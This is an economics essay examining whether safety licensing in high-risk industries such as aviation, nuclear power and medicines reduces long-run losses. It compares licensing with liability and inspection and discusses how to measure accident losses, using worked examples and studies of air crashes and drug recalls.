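# Do safety licensing regimes reduce long-run losses in high-risk industries?

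## What a safety licence is and what it is meant to save

A safety licensing regime forbids an activity or product until a public authority approves it, and lets the authority withdraw that approval later. The strictest regimes cover industries where one failure can kill many people, or where users cannot judge the danger for themselves. Before airlines can carry passengers in a new aircraft model, the authority must find that its design meets the safety standards and issue a type certificate. A company needs permission both to build a nuclear reactor and to run it. A drug company must satisfy the regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Requirements for medical devices increase with the risk, so a new artificial heart valve needs approval before it is sold, while a bandage usually does not.

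Governments justify safety licensing mainly by the accidents it prevents. Accidents kill and injure people, and they cost money in compensation, repairs and lost customers. Licensing also costs money, and that spending shows up in budgets immediately, while the savings build up over decades and are hard to count because an accident that did not happen leaves no record. It is therefore still unclear whether the savings exceed the costs, even in industries that governments have licensed for generations.

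Some researchers and developers now want governments to license the most advanced artificial intelligence models as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method "approval regulation", meaning that the developer must carry out a minimum of testing and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They give several reasons to doubt that simply copying this method would suit AI, including the difficulty of defining the product. The proposal's appeal still comes from the older licensed industries, so what licensing achieved there matters for AI too.

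### Licences and the alternatives

Unlike most other safety rules, a licence requires approval before an activity begins. *Licensing and Permitting*, guidance that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched in November 2025 for its mostly rich member countries, describes this as a "go or don't go" process. It advises governments to keep licences for cases where the damage would be serious and irreversible, and where they could not control the activity effectively once it had started. Many licences have other purposes, such as rationing radio spectrum or water, and some general business licences have no clear connection with risk.

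The authority can also suspend or revoke a licence. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how US federal agencies make decisions, includes both in its definition of licensing, along with granting a permission. It also counts certificates, approvals and registrations as licences, so a permission's legal name is a poor guide to how it works. It is more useful to ask who acts, when, and whether they can stop the activity.

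| Tool | Who acts | When | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority | Before the activity starts, and later if the authority suspends or revokes the licence | Full: operating without a licence is illegal |
| Certification | A public authority or a private body | Usually before use | Only where the law forbids operating without the certificate |
| Registration | The firm, which files its details | At or before the start | Little: the authority learns who is operating, but seldom judges how safely |
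| Self-certification | The manufacturer | Before sale | None before sale; the authority can act afterwards |
| Inspection | A public authority or its contractors | While the activity is under way | Indirect: a bad result can lead to a fine, a recall or the loss of a licence |
| Liability | The victim, through a court | After the harm | None directly: the prospect of paying is the deterrent |

Certification is the most ambiguous of these terms. An American car mechanic's certificate shows that the mechanic passed an exam, but a mechanic without one may generally still repair cars. An aircraft's type certificate also shows that a standard was met, but it works as a licence because the law keeps uncertified designs out of airline service. *FAA Aviation Certification* (Elwell, 2019), testimony to a congressional subcommittee by the deputy head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes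 a case in which the agency used its powers both to allow an aircraft into service and to remove it. The FAA finished certifying Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 and grounded it two years later, after two crashes in five months. Grounding is legally distinct from revoking a certificate, but the difference was slight for an airline that had the aircraft in its fleet.

The United States regulates car safety without licensing cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes binding safety standards, and manufacturers must file their details with the agency. But according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025), no car needs the agency's approval before sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets the standards, must take "reasonable care" in doing so, and risks a penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation.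 NHTSA tests cars after they go on sale. According to *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office, the office buys new cars from dealers and contractors test them. An apparent failure opens an investigation that can end in a recall. The public therefore bears the risk of an unsafe model until the agency finds the problem, whereas a licensing regime would keep the model off the market until the authority had approved it.

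Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics, distinguishes two main forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Liability gives a firm that expects to pay for its accidents a reason to prevent them, without requiring it to get permission before starting work. Shavell points out that liability can also be cheap to run, because legal costs arise only when harm does. Under licensing, every applicant bears the cost of applying, including the many who would never have hurt anyone.

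Most dangerous industries are subject to several of these tools at once. An airline holds licences, is inspected and can be sued after a crash. The saving from a licence is therefore the losses it prevents beyond those that inspections and lawsuits would prevent anyway. That may be much less than the difference in losses between a regulated industry and one with none of these tools.

### Expected loss, private and social

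To value that saving, economists start from expected loss, which is the probability of each possible failure multiplied by its cost, added up over all failures. Shavell gives the example of a firm whose work carries a 1% chance of releasing pollution that would do $1 million of harm. The expected loss is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. If the firm also had a 10% chance of a small leak that would do $20,000 of harm, its expected loss would rise by $2,000 to $12,000.

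These are social losses, meaning what the failures cost everyone. The private loss is what they cost the firm, and it can be much smaller. Shavell's firm has assets of only $100,000, so the big release would take everything it has and still leave its victims without nine-tenths of what it owes them. Lawyers call such a firm judgement-proof. Even under strict liability, its expected loss from the big release is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. It can pay for the small leak in full, so the private and social losses from that leak are both $2,000. The firm's total expected loss is therefore $3,000, compared with $12,000 for society, and the big release accounts for the whole difference.

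Suppose a $3,000 safety valve halves the chance of the big release, saving society $5,000 in expected losses but saving the firm only $500. Because of this gap, a firm that looks only at its own accounts will not buy the valve. A licensing authority could make the valve a condition of operating, and society would avoid $5,000 in expected losses for $3,000.

That $2,000 saving doesn't include the cost of licensing. If preparing and reviewing the application costs $1,000, society is still $1,000 better off, but if it costs $2,500, society is $500 worse off even though the plant is safer. The relevant measure is the net saving, which is the losses avoided because of licensing, minus the costs of compliance, administration and delay, and minus any harm that the licence merely moves elsewhere.

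### The claim in four links

The claim that licensing pays for itself is really four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Licensing changes who enters the industry, or how the firms in it behave.
2. That change makes failures rarer or milder.
3. Total losses fall, counting harm outside the licensed activity as well as inside it.
4. The fall in losses is larger than what licensing costs.

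*Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) describes a similar sequence for pollution rules. A rule is supposed to change what firms do, and that change is supposed to improve the environment. The paper treats comparing benefits with costs as a further, higher standard, which a policy can fail to meet even when it cleans the air.

Any of the links can fail. The first fails if firms would have run the same tests and fitted the same valves without a licence because their customers or insurers insisted. The second fails if the authority examines the wrong things. The third can fail even when the licensed product becomes safer. If certification makes flying more expensive and some travellers drive instead, deaths on the road offset lives saved in the air. The fourth failed in the valve example when the paperwork cost $2,500.

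People often offer evidence for one link as if it were evidence for all four. An authority can most easily count applications refused, hours of review and violations found, but these bear on the first link at most. Bennear and Coglianese call such counts outputs, and distinguish them from outcomes such as a fall in pollution. The OECD likewise tells licensing authorities to judge themselves by results such as the level of safety for workers. Elwell used outputs to defend the 737 MAX's certification, telling the subcommittee that FAA engineers and test pilots had spent 110,000 hours on it and had flown or supported 297 test flights. Those figures show that the FAA did a great deal of work, but they do not rebut the evidence from the two crashes, which concerned the second link.

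Outcomes are hard to learn from when disasters are rare. Suppose the polluting firm's 1% is its chance of a big release in any one year. Without the valve, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a release. With the valve, which halves the yearly risk, the chance is about 95%. A decade without a release is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of whether the valve was worth having.

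### Why a good safety record does not settle the question

The most common argument for licensing is that the licensed industries are now very safe. Aviation is indeed very safe. Elwell reported that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997, and that one airline passenger had died in the country in ten years, over more than 90 million flights. Elwell took this record as confirmation that the FAA's certification process produces safe designs.

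But by Elwell's own account, some version of that process had existed for more than 60 years. American airliners needed certificates in both 1997 and 2019, so the 94% measures the difference between two periods of licensing. That difference might reflect better licensing, since the FAA has amended its rules for large transport aircraft more than 130 times since 1964, but it might equally reflect better engines, navigation and pilot training, some of which would have come without any rule. The figure also leaves out the deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes, because it counts only American accidents and the aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, even though the FAA had certified the design.

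Car safety complicates any argument that relies on the trend. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* puts the US death rate at 18.65 per 100 million miles driven in 1923 and 1.38 in 2023, a fall of 93%. The council puts the 2024 rate at 1.30. Cars needed no premarket approval during this period, and for the first four decades they faced no federal safety standards either, since NHTSA published the first in 1967. The road figures show that the danger of a technology can fall by nine-tenths without anyone approving the product in advance. The comparison with aviation is loose, though, because cars took a century to improve and aviation took about two decades, and drivers need a licence even though cars do not.

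Airlines are far safer than American roads, where 42,789 people died in 2024. A defender of licensing could cite this gap and argue that the level of safety matters more than the trend. The level does matter, and a record as bad as the roads' would count against the FAA. But airliners also have two professional pilots, controlled airspace, and owners who stand to lose an expensive aircraft and many customers in a crash, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to certification.

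Simple comparisons can make a regulation look more effective than it is, as a case from air pollution shows. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties with too much sulphur dioxide in their air faced stricter rules than the rest, and sulphur dioxide then fell faster in those counties. Bennear and Coglianese report that the economist Michael Greenstone analysed nearly twenty years of data and found that most of the apparent effect disappeared when he allowed for other differences between the counties, such as income, employment and population. The remaining effect was small and generally not statistically significant.

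Greenstone could make that correction because some counties were not subject to the stricter rules, and they could be used to estimate what would have happened without those rules. The comparison could not capture any effect the Act had equally on all counties. The effect of certification is even harder to estimate for airliners, because every large American passenger jet needs a certificate and there is no uncertified fleet for comparison.

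## How licensing could lower losses, and how it could raise them

The accident trend alone isn't enough to estimate the effect of licensing, because there is no uncertified fleet for comparison. If licensing prevents harm, it does so by changing what people in the industry do, and each possible change would produce different evidence. Researchers who first identify the mechanism can then work out which evidence would support the claim and which would count against it.

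### How a licence could prevent harm

The most obvious way licensing could lower losses is for the authority to refuse products it finds dangerous. If this works, the products a country refuses should do more harm where they are sold than the products it approves. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) gives an example on each side. Keeping thalidomide off the American market averted severe harm, but the US also banned cyclamate sweeteners, although other countries have produced little evidence that they are harmful. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict an authority is, because companies that expect a refusal often drop the product before applying, so a strict authority and a lax one could both refuse very few applications.

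An authority can also demand tests, which matters because a company may prefer not to know how dangerous its product is. Figueroa and colleagues model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. Spending a fifth of them on investigation gives the firm a one in five chance of learning the harm but makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator in the model can act only once the product is on sale, and can fine the firm only with proof of harm. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so proof could only lead to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, but if the harm were proven, it would take the firm's whole profit in fines. The firm doesn't investigate in either case because it would gain nothing from doing so.

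Licensing changes the model's starting point, because an applicant can't get permission without test results. If the mechanism works, companies run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and the results change a design, a warning or a decision, while tests that change none of these only add to the cost.

The authority can also set a minimum level of care, as with the safety valve, and refuse to license any firm below it. The improvement should then come mainly from firms that used to fall short. If firms that were already well above the minimum improve just as much, something other than the standard is probably responsible.

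A regulator can suspend a firm's licence after approval, and that threat may deter violations. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, note that the FAA rarely grounds aircraft. It grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed more than 270 people, and let it fly again when investigators blamed maintenance rather than the structure. Groundings could be rare because the threat is strong enough that nobody risks one, or because nobody believes the threat and the FAA seldom acts on it. Inspections of other licence holders after one is suspended would provide better evidence, since they should find fewer violations if the threat works.

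A licence can also require its holder to report incidents, so that others learn from them. American drug companies must report adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients can do so too, but Henry and colleagues describe the system as full of reporting problems. If compulsory reporting works, reports should rise at first, as firms disclose what they used to keep quiet, and then the same failures should recur less often. A jump in reports soon after a licensing law therefore doesn't show that the industry has become more dangerous. Governments can require reports from unlicensed firms as well, so licensing improves reporting only to the extent that firms disclose more because they fear losing their licence.

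Finally, licensing may keep a market from collapsing when buyers cannot judge quality. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* described the problem using the example of used cars. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, but only the owner knows how good it is. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, and the market collapses even though each sale would have made both sides better off.

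Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that a minimum quality standard can help in such a market. If an authority bars the sale of every car worth less than $1,000 to its owner, all the remaining owners will sell at $2,000, and the average car will be worth $2,250 to a buyer. If licensing works this way, sales rise when it begins, even if prices rise too. But accident losses fall only if the trusted product replaces something more dangerous, or if careful firms keep customers whom a careless rival's accident would have scared away.

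### When regulation works better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine whether regulation or liability works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about care to the firm, which is an advantage when the firm knows the most about the risk. No authority could know the chance that a particular tree will fall on a neighbour's garage, an example from Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). An authority may know more when judging the risk takes medical or ecological expertise. Regulation also has the advantage when firms couldn't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued. A worker with lung cancer may be unable to show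 whether it came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes, and some harms are spread so thinly that no single victim finds a suit worthwhile. Liability tends to cost less to administer, although court cases are expensive once they arise. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

These points apply differently across the licensed industries. After a plane crash, it is usually clear which aircraft crashed and who made it, so a lawsuit is likely. A medicine's side effects can look like ordinary illness, and a reactor accident could cost far more than the reactor's owner has. In all three industries, though, the manufacturer or operator often knows more about its product than the authority does, which counts against relying on regulation alone.

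Shavell's companion paper illustrates everything except administrative cost with a numerical example. An accident at each firm would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. Every extra $10 spent on care cuts a firm's chance of an accident by about 63%. Each firm knows how much harm it would do, but the authority knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for all firms. Without liability, the best standard would be $86.12 of spending on care, which is right for a firm that would do $55,000 of harm, too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm adjust its care to its own risk, but firms spend too little if they might escape a suit or be unable to pay.

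| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit after an accident | Better tool, if only one is available | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Where liability is fairly strong, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits already pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. A standard that looks lax may therefore be about right, as long as lawsuits remain possible.

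Shavell thinks the way courts and regulators actually divide the work roughly fits this theory. But he warns against reading too much into the match, because interest groups also influence which industries governments regulate.

### A firm that cannot pay

The firm with the safety valve was small, but large firms can be judgement-proof too. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. Spending $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $10 million, so society would save $90 million for $50 million. But the firm can lose only $1 billion, so its expected liability would fall by just $9 million a year, from $10 million to $1 million, and it would not spend the $50 million.

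The firm would need assets of about $5.6 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Concern for its reputation would not change the firm's decision if the $1 billion already includes the value of the business, because the firm cannot lose more than it has. A legal cap on liability, like the one for American nuclear plants, has the same effect as a shortage of assets. If an authority required the precaution for a license, society would gain $40 million a year, minus the cost of running the licensing regime.

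The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the problem is milder under the negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. In this example, that rule would raise the firm's saving from $9 million to $10 million, which is still far too little.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it, so an insured firm would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $90 million in premiums. The firm would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because the precaution and the premium together cost $60 million and its expected loss without either is only $10 million. The remedy depends on how well the insurer can check the firm's precautions. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear utility whose insurer cannot tell how well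 it trains its operators. The premium is then the same however good the training is, and the utility has less reason to train them than if its own assets were at stake.

A government could instead require the firm to own enough assets to pay for an accident. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out firms that ought to operate.

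Licensing also leaves a problem that insurance could solve. A licensed firm must meet the safety standard, but it does not pay for all the harm it may still cause, so it may keep running a plant that should close. Suppose a plant earns $55 million a year before safety costs. The required precaution costs $50 million and the firm's expected liability is $1 million, so the firm keeps $4 million and stays open. But the remaining expected harm is $10 million, so society is $5 million worse off than if the plant closed.

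### Approval, withdrawal or liability

Sometimes neither the firm nor the authority knows how dangerous a product is until people use it. Henry and colleagues model that case with a product that is either good or bad for society. Before launch, the firm pays for tests that gradually show which it is. After launch, use of the product provides more evidence at no direct cost, but the public suffers in the meantime if the product is bad.

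Under the ideal policy, the company abandons testing if the probability that the product is good falls below one cut-off, and launches if the probability rises above a higher one. It withdraws a launched product if the probability falls below a third cut-off between those two. Without regulation or liability, the company in the model would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

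The best way to correct this depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. Suppose the product earns the company $10 million a month, and society gains $30 million a month if the product is good and loses $40 million if it is bad. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would gain $10 million or lose $40 million. Leaving aside the value of further evidence, it would keep selling the product only if the chance that it was good was above 80%. Society's break-even point is about 57%, so full liability would drive out products worth keeping. Courts could reduce damages until the company withdrew the product at society's break-even point, but the company would then have only a third of society's stake in the outcome while paying the entire cost of testing, so it would test too little.

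Instead of relying on liability, an authority can order a product withdrawn. The company then keeps its earnings until the order comes, so it has more reason to test than under a liability rule that leads to withdrawal at the same point. If the authority also has to approve the launch, it can prevent a premature one, but the company still decides how long to test. When outsiders gain little from a good product, the company persists too long with doubtful ones, and some liability helps discourage this. When outsiders gain a lot, the company gives up too soon. The best policy is then to shield it from lawsuits and make both approval and continued sale somewhat easier than would otherwise be ideal. If outsiders gain nothing, full liability alone is enough.

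Henry and colleagues argue that actual regulation follows this pattern. Most ordinary products need no approval and are subject mainly to liability. Aircraft, which have intermediate benefits for outsiders, face both approval and substantial liability, while medicines face long trials and few lawsuits. The prediction that approval will be lenient fits medicines badly, since they take twelve years on average to get from preclinical testing to FDA approval. Henry and colleagues attribute this to weak supervision after approval and to research subsidies, which reduce the need for leniency. Because the theory allows so many adjustments, the fit only weakly supports it.

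The model also puts no limit on what the company can pay. If the company's assets would not cover a catastrophe, liability works less well and the case for approval is stronger than in the model. The model also assumes that withdrawal costs nothing. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to undo and works out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. If the harm cannot be undone, withdrawal does not help the people already affected.

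### How licensing could raise losses

A licence can weaken the threat of lawsuits where firms have a compliance defence, which lets them defeat or limit a claim by showing that they met the regulator's requirements. In Shavell's example with $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard required only $70 of spending on safety because liability made most firms spend more. A firm that could do $100,000 of harm would spend about $89. If meeting the standard protected it completely from liability, it would spend $70, and its chance of an accident would rise from about 1 in 7,200 to about 1 in 1,100. The effect should be strongest among large firms, because small ones could already escape much of the damages through bankruptcy. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) tests this prediction on American medical devices.

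The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer, however, support the defence when an innovation benefits society more than its maker. They argue that meeting safety standards should then sometimes exempt a firm from liability and sometimes only reduce its penalties, because the fear of lawsuits could otherwise keep useful products from appearing. Their argument relies on standards that distinguish risky firms from safe ones reasonably well.

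Approval can also make other people less careful. Suppose a hospital's own checks catch half of all dangerous equipment, and the licensing authority's review catches 60%. Together they would catch 80% if their mistakes were unrelated. But if the hospital stops checking once equipment is licensed, the share caught rises only from 50% to 60%. A hospital whose own checks caught 70% would make its patients less safe by relying on the authority alone. Buyers cutting their own testing after licensing begins would be a sign of this problem.

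Stricter rules for new equipment can keep old equipment in use. Suppose an old plant has a 1% yearly chance of an accident, a new design would have a 0.5% chance without licensing, and licensing would lower that to 0.4%. Switching immediately to the unlicensed design would mean an expected 0.15 accidents over 30 years. If licensing makes the owner keep the old plant for five more years, the expected number is also 0.15, with 0.05 from the old plant and 0.10 from the new one. If the delay is any longer, licensing increases the expected number of accidents, even though it makes the new plant safer. An estimate based only on licensed new plants would miss this effect, so the data should include the age of the equipment in use.

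The cost of approval may keep out new firms, including some with safer products. Having fewer firms may also mean less investigation of harm. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, each competitor investigates less than a monopolist would, but together they may investigate more. But the firms kept out are often small, and small firms are the most likely to be judgement-proof. Losing them could make the industry safer or more dangerous, depending on whether their products would have been safer than those already on sale.

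All of this assumes that the authority is trying to reduce harm. Henry and colleagues assume this too, while acknowledging that industries can easily capture specialised regulators. An authority may depend on the firms it licenses for technical knowledge, and the FAA lets aircraft manufacturers do some of the certification work. An authority that depends on the firms it regulates may approve too readily, or protect established firms from newcomers. Leland warned that a profession setting its own standards would tend to set them too high, which protects its existing members from competition.

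Fear of blame can make regulators too cautious. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whose critics will know how the product turned out, and finds that the regulator may limit or delay approval even when no new evidence is coming. In approval records, capture should appear as easy approvals for established firms and obstacles for newcomers, whereas fear of blame should slow approvals for both.

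## Deciding which losses to count

Shavell assumed that the polluting firm in his example could do $1 million of harm. After a real accident, someone has to estimate the harm from hospital records, repair bills, court settlements and company accounts. These records measure different things and often overlap, so two careful people can reach very different totals for the same accident, and therefore very different values for a licence that would have prevented it.

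### Private losses, social losses and transfers

Some accident losses are losses to society, whoever pays for them. People die or get hurt, buildings and equipment are destroyed, and the clean-up takes labour and materials that could have been used for something else. Other costs are transfers, which move money from one party to another without using anything up. A fine makes the firm poorer and the government richer by the same amount. Compensation moves money from the firm to its victims or customers, as when Boeing paid airlines for the grounding of the 737 MAX.

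The production and customers a firm loses after an accident are partly transfers. If the customers buy from a rival, the rival earns much of the profit that the firm loses, and society loses only the rest. Lenders and insurers may also charge the firm more, but they receive what it pays. Rivals who did nothing wrong can lose money too, if customers abandon the whole industry or the government tightens the rules for everyone.

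Deaths are the hardest losses to put in the same units as the others. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident, and each would pay $100 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies have used similar figures. This does not mean anyone would accept $10 million to die, or that a rescue should stop once it has cost that much.

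Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from surveys, or from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. But workers may not know the risks they are taking. Poor people will also pay less for safety because they have less money, so governments generally apply one average value to everybody. A rule that costs $60 million and prevents eight deaths is worth having at $10 million a life but not at $5 million, so a good analysis gives results for a range of values.

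Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant kills ten people. The owner has no insurance but can pay everything it owes.

| Item | Firm's loss | Society's loss | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths | – | $100 million | The firm pays only compensation |
| Compensation to the families | $60 million | – | Transfer to the families |
| Destroyed plant | $200 million | $200 million | None |
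| Clean-up | $300 million | $300 million | None |
| Fine | $150 million | – | Transfer to the government |
| Profit lost during rebuilding | $120 million | $30 million | Rivals earn the other $90 million |
| Higher interest and premiums | $20 million | – | Transfer to lenders and insurers |
| Total | $850 million | $630 million | |

Adding up every item at its full amount would give $950 million, which overstates the social loss by half. Compensation is easy to double-count because the $60 million and the $100 million both refer to the same ten deaths. The plant is also easy to double-count. Buyers value a plant for the profits it will earn, so adding all its future profits to its full market value would count the same loss twice.

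The firm loses more than society here, unlike Shavell's judgement-proof firm. Whether a licence is worth its cost depends on the social loss, while the private loss helps to predict how much care the firm would take without one.

Insurance changes who bears a loss but not its size. If an insurer had paid for the plant, the $200 million loss would have moved from the firm's accounts to the insurer's, and the total loss to society would have been the same. Insured values can therefore help measure property losses, as they do for ships, but they leave out harm to the crew.

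### Losses in different years

Economists compare the immediate costs of licensing with its later savings by discounting future amounts. They divide each amount by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years away. The usual reason is that money not spent today can earn a return.

Suppose a $10 million safety review would prevent a $30 million loss 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 3%, that loss is worth $12.4 million today, so the review is worthwhile. At 7%, it is worth only $3.9 million, so the review costs more than it saves. Both rates are plausible, so if an estimate reports only one, readers may not see that its conclusion depends on the choice of rate.

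Discounting is more controversial when the future losses are deaths. At 3%, 369 deaths in 200 years' time count the same as one death today, which seems wrong to people who think that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. The main argument for discounting is that society could invest the money and save more people later. This is fairly convincing over 20 years, but over 200 years it depends on institutions keeping the money invested and then spending it on safety.

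### Reading a loss from a share price

Fines and repair bills eventually appear in a firm's accounts, but lost trust does not have an entry of its own. Economists try to measure it with an event study, which estimates a loss from the unusual movement of a firm's share price when bad news arrives. The method has five steps:

1. Find the day the news reached investors, and choose a window around it, such as that day and the next.
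2. Use an earlier, quieter period to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. This gives α, its average daily return when the market is flat, and β, its sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1.5 usually falls about 1.5% when the market falls 1%.
3. For each day in the window, subtract the predicted return from the actual one: abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).
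4. Add up the abnormal returns over the window, and average the totals if there are several similar events.
5. Multiply the result by the firm's market value just before the news.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion announces a dangerous defect, and its shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 1%. If α is zero and β is 1, the predicted return is -1% and the abnormal return is -4%, so the news cost shareholders $2 billion. If investors expect lawsuits, fines and repairs to cost the firm $1.4 billion, the remaining $0.6 billion is the reputational loss, meaning the profit investors expect the firm to lose because customers and business partners trust it less.

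The $2 billion fall in market value already includes the $1.4 billion in fines, lawsuits and repairs. Adding the two would give $3.4 billion and count those costs twice.

The estimate of reputational loss is also only as accurate as the estimate of the other costs. If investors expected those costs to be $2 billion, there was no reputational loss. If they expected insurers to pay $1 billion of the $1.4 billion, the reputational loss was $1.6 billion. Because the reputational loss is whatever the other items don't explain, it can include costs unrelated to trust, such as the cost of new regulation.

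Ordinary price movements also make losses hard to detect. If a share typically moves 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, nobody can detect a 0.5% loss from one event. Averaging over 100 unrelated events reduces the typical error to 0.15%, which is small enough to detect the loss. Recalls are common enough to suit this method, but disasters in the licensed industries are much rarer. Pozo and Schroeder (2015) describe the method's use on American meat and poultry recalls, of which there were almost 1,300 between 1994 and 2013.

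### Air crashes

Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they cannot insure against passengers staying away. If passengers do stay away, an airline has a reason to fly safely even without a regulator. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested this by comparing demand after accidents with the demand otherwise expected, and by measuring the change in the airline's share value.

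Researchers found little or no fall in demand after crashes before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* puts the average shareholder loss at $4.5 million and the temporary fall in demand at about 15% of a month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves little by flying a seat empty, so losing $40 million in revenue should cost shareholders far more than $4.5 million. The $40 million figure is probably the less reliable one, since the evidence for any fall in demand was weak.

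Either way, the fall in share value was small next to the total social cost of a crash, as Borenstein and Zimmerman also concluded. Even at only $1 million a life, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society $100 million in deaths alone, 22 times what the shareholders lost. This gap weakens the claim that reputation would keep airlines safe without regulation. But all these airlines were already regulated, and some passengers may have kept flying because they trusted the government to ground a dangerous airline. Without licensing, a crash might frighten away many more passengers.

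Investors seemed to care who was at fault. A study described in *flight equity* (1987), an article in the policy magazine Regulation, found that crashes caused by pilot error cost airlines 2.4% of their share value, or $7.3 million on average, while other crashes had no effect. An airline can lose an aircraft and face claims in both kinds of crash, so the difference is better evidence of lost trust than the average loss over all crashes. The difference could still include some expected cost of closer government supervision.

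Aircraft manufacturers lost more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found an average loss of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Chalk tried to separate the market's effect from those of regulation and lawsuits, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits did not explain the whole loss.

The largest estimate is the least useful for an account of losses. Kaplanski and Levy (2010) found in *Sentiment and stock prices* that the stock market as a whole fell by an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, although they put the actual loss at no more than $1 billion. Prices recovered within two days. They attribute the fall, which was greater in small and risky stocks, to investors' anxiety. Crediting aviation licensing with saving $60 billion for each disaster it prevented would therefore count a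 temporary fall in prices as a permanent loss.

### Drug recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders lost much more from recalls of American drugs and cars than the recalls cost to carry out. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, cites their estimate that a firm's value falls by twelve times the direct cost. Jovanovic treats the excess as lost reputation and, using data on makers of transport equipment from 1978 to 2007, estimates that reputation made up 8.3% of these firms' value. In Jovanovic's model, even this penalty is too small to make firms take the right amount of care. The model assumes that buyers cannot judge quality before they pay and learn about it only from recalls, so the result applies less well to products that experts test independently.

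Jarrell and Peltzman also found that competitors' shareholders lost money. This may be because a dangerous drug makes patients distrust every drug, but Dranove and Olsen (1994) offer a different explanation in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*. They studied drugs recalled just before Congress tightened American drug testing in 1962. News of the side effects lowered the share prices of the drugs' makers and of the industry as a whole, and Dranove and Olsen ran three tests to find out why.

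First, they looked at sales of other drugs, which did not fall, so patients had apparently not lost faith in medicines generally. They then looked at European drug companies that did little business in the US and found no effect on their shares. Last, they examined recalls in the 1970s and 1980s, when no comparable law was pending, and found that only the makers of the recalled drugs lost value. All three results fit the idea that investors in the early 1960s expected new testing rules to cost the industry money. The third also conflicts with Jarrell and Peltzman's finding about competitors, which matters because Jarrell and Peltzman's data come from much the same period.

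The Tylenol poisonings support Dranove and Olsen's explanation. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller, killing seven people, and the government then required tamper-resistant packaging. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992) found that Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, lost 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Another 28 drug companies lost an average of $310 million each, or $8.7 billion in total. Their shares fell around the proceedings on the packaging rules, not around the poisonings.

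If that reading is right, the $8.7 billion is mostly an estimate of what regulation would cost, and it belongs with compliance costs. Counting it as an accident loss would treat the cost of safety rules as a loss that those rules prevent. It would also make licensing look most beneficial where investors expected it to be most burdensome.

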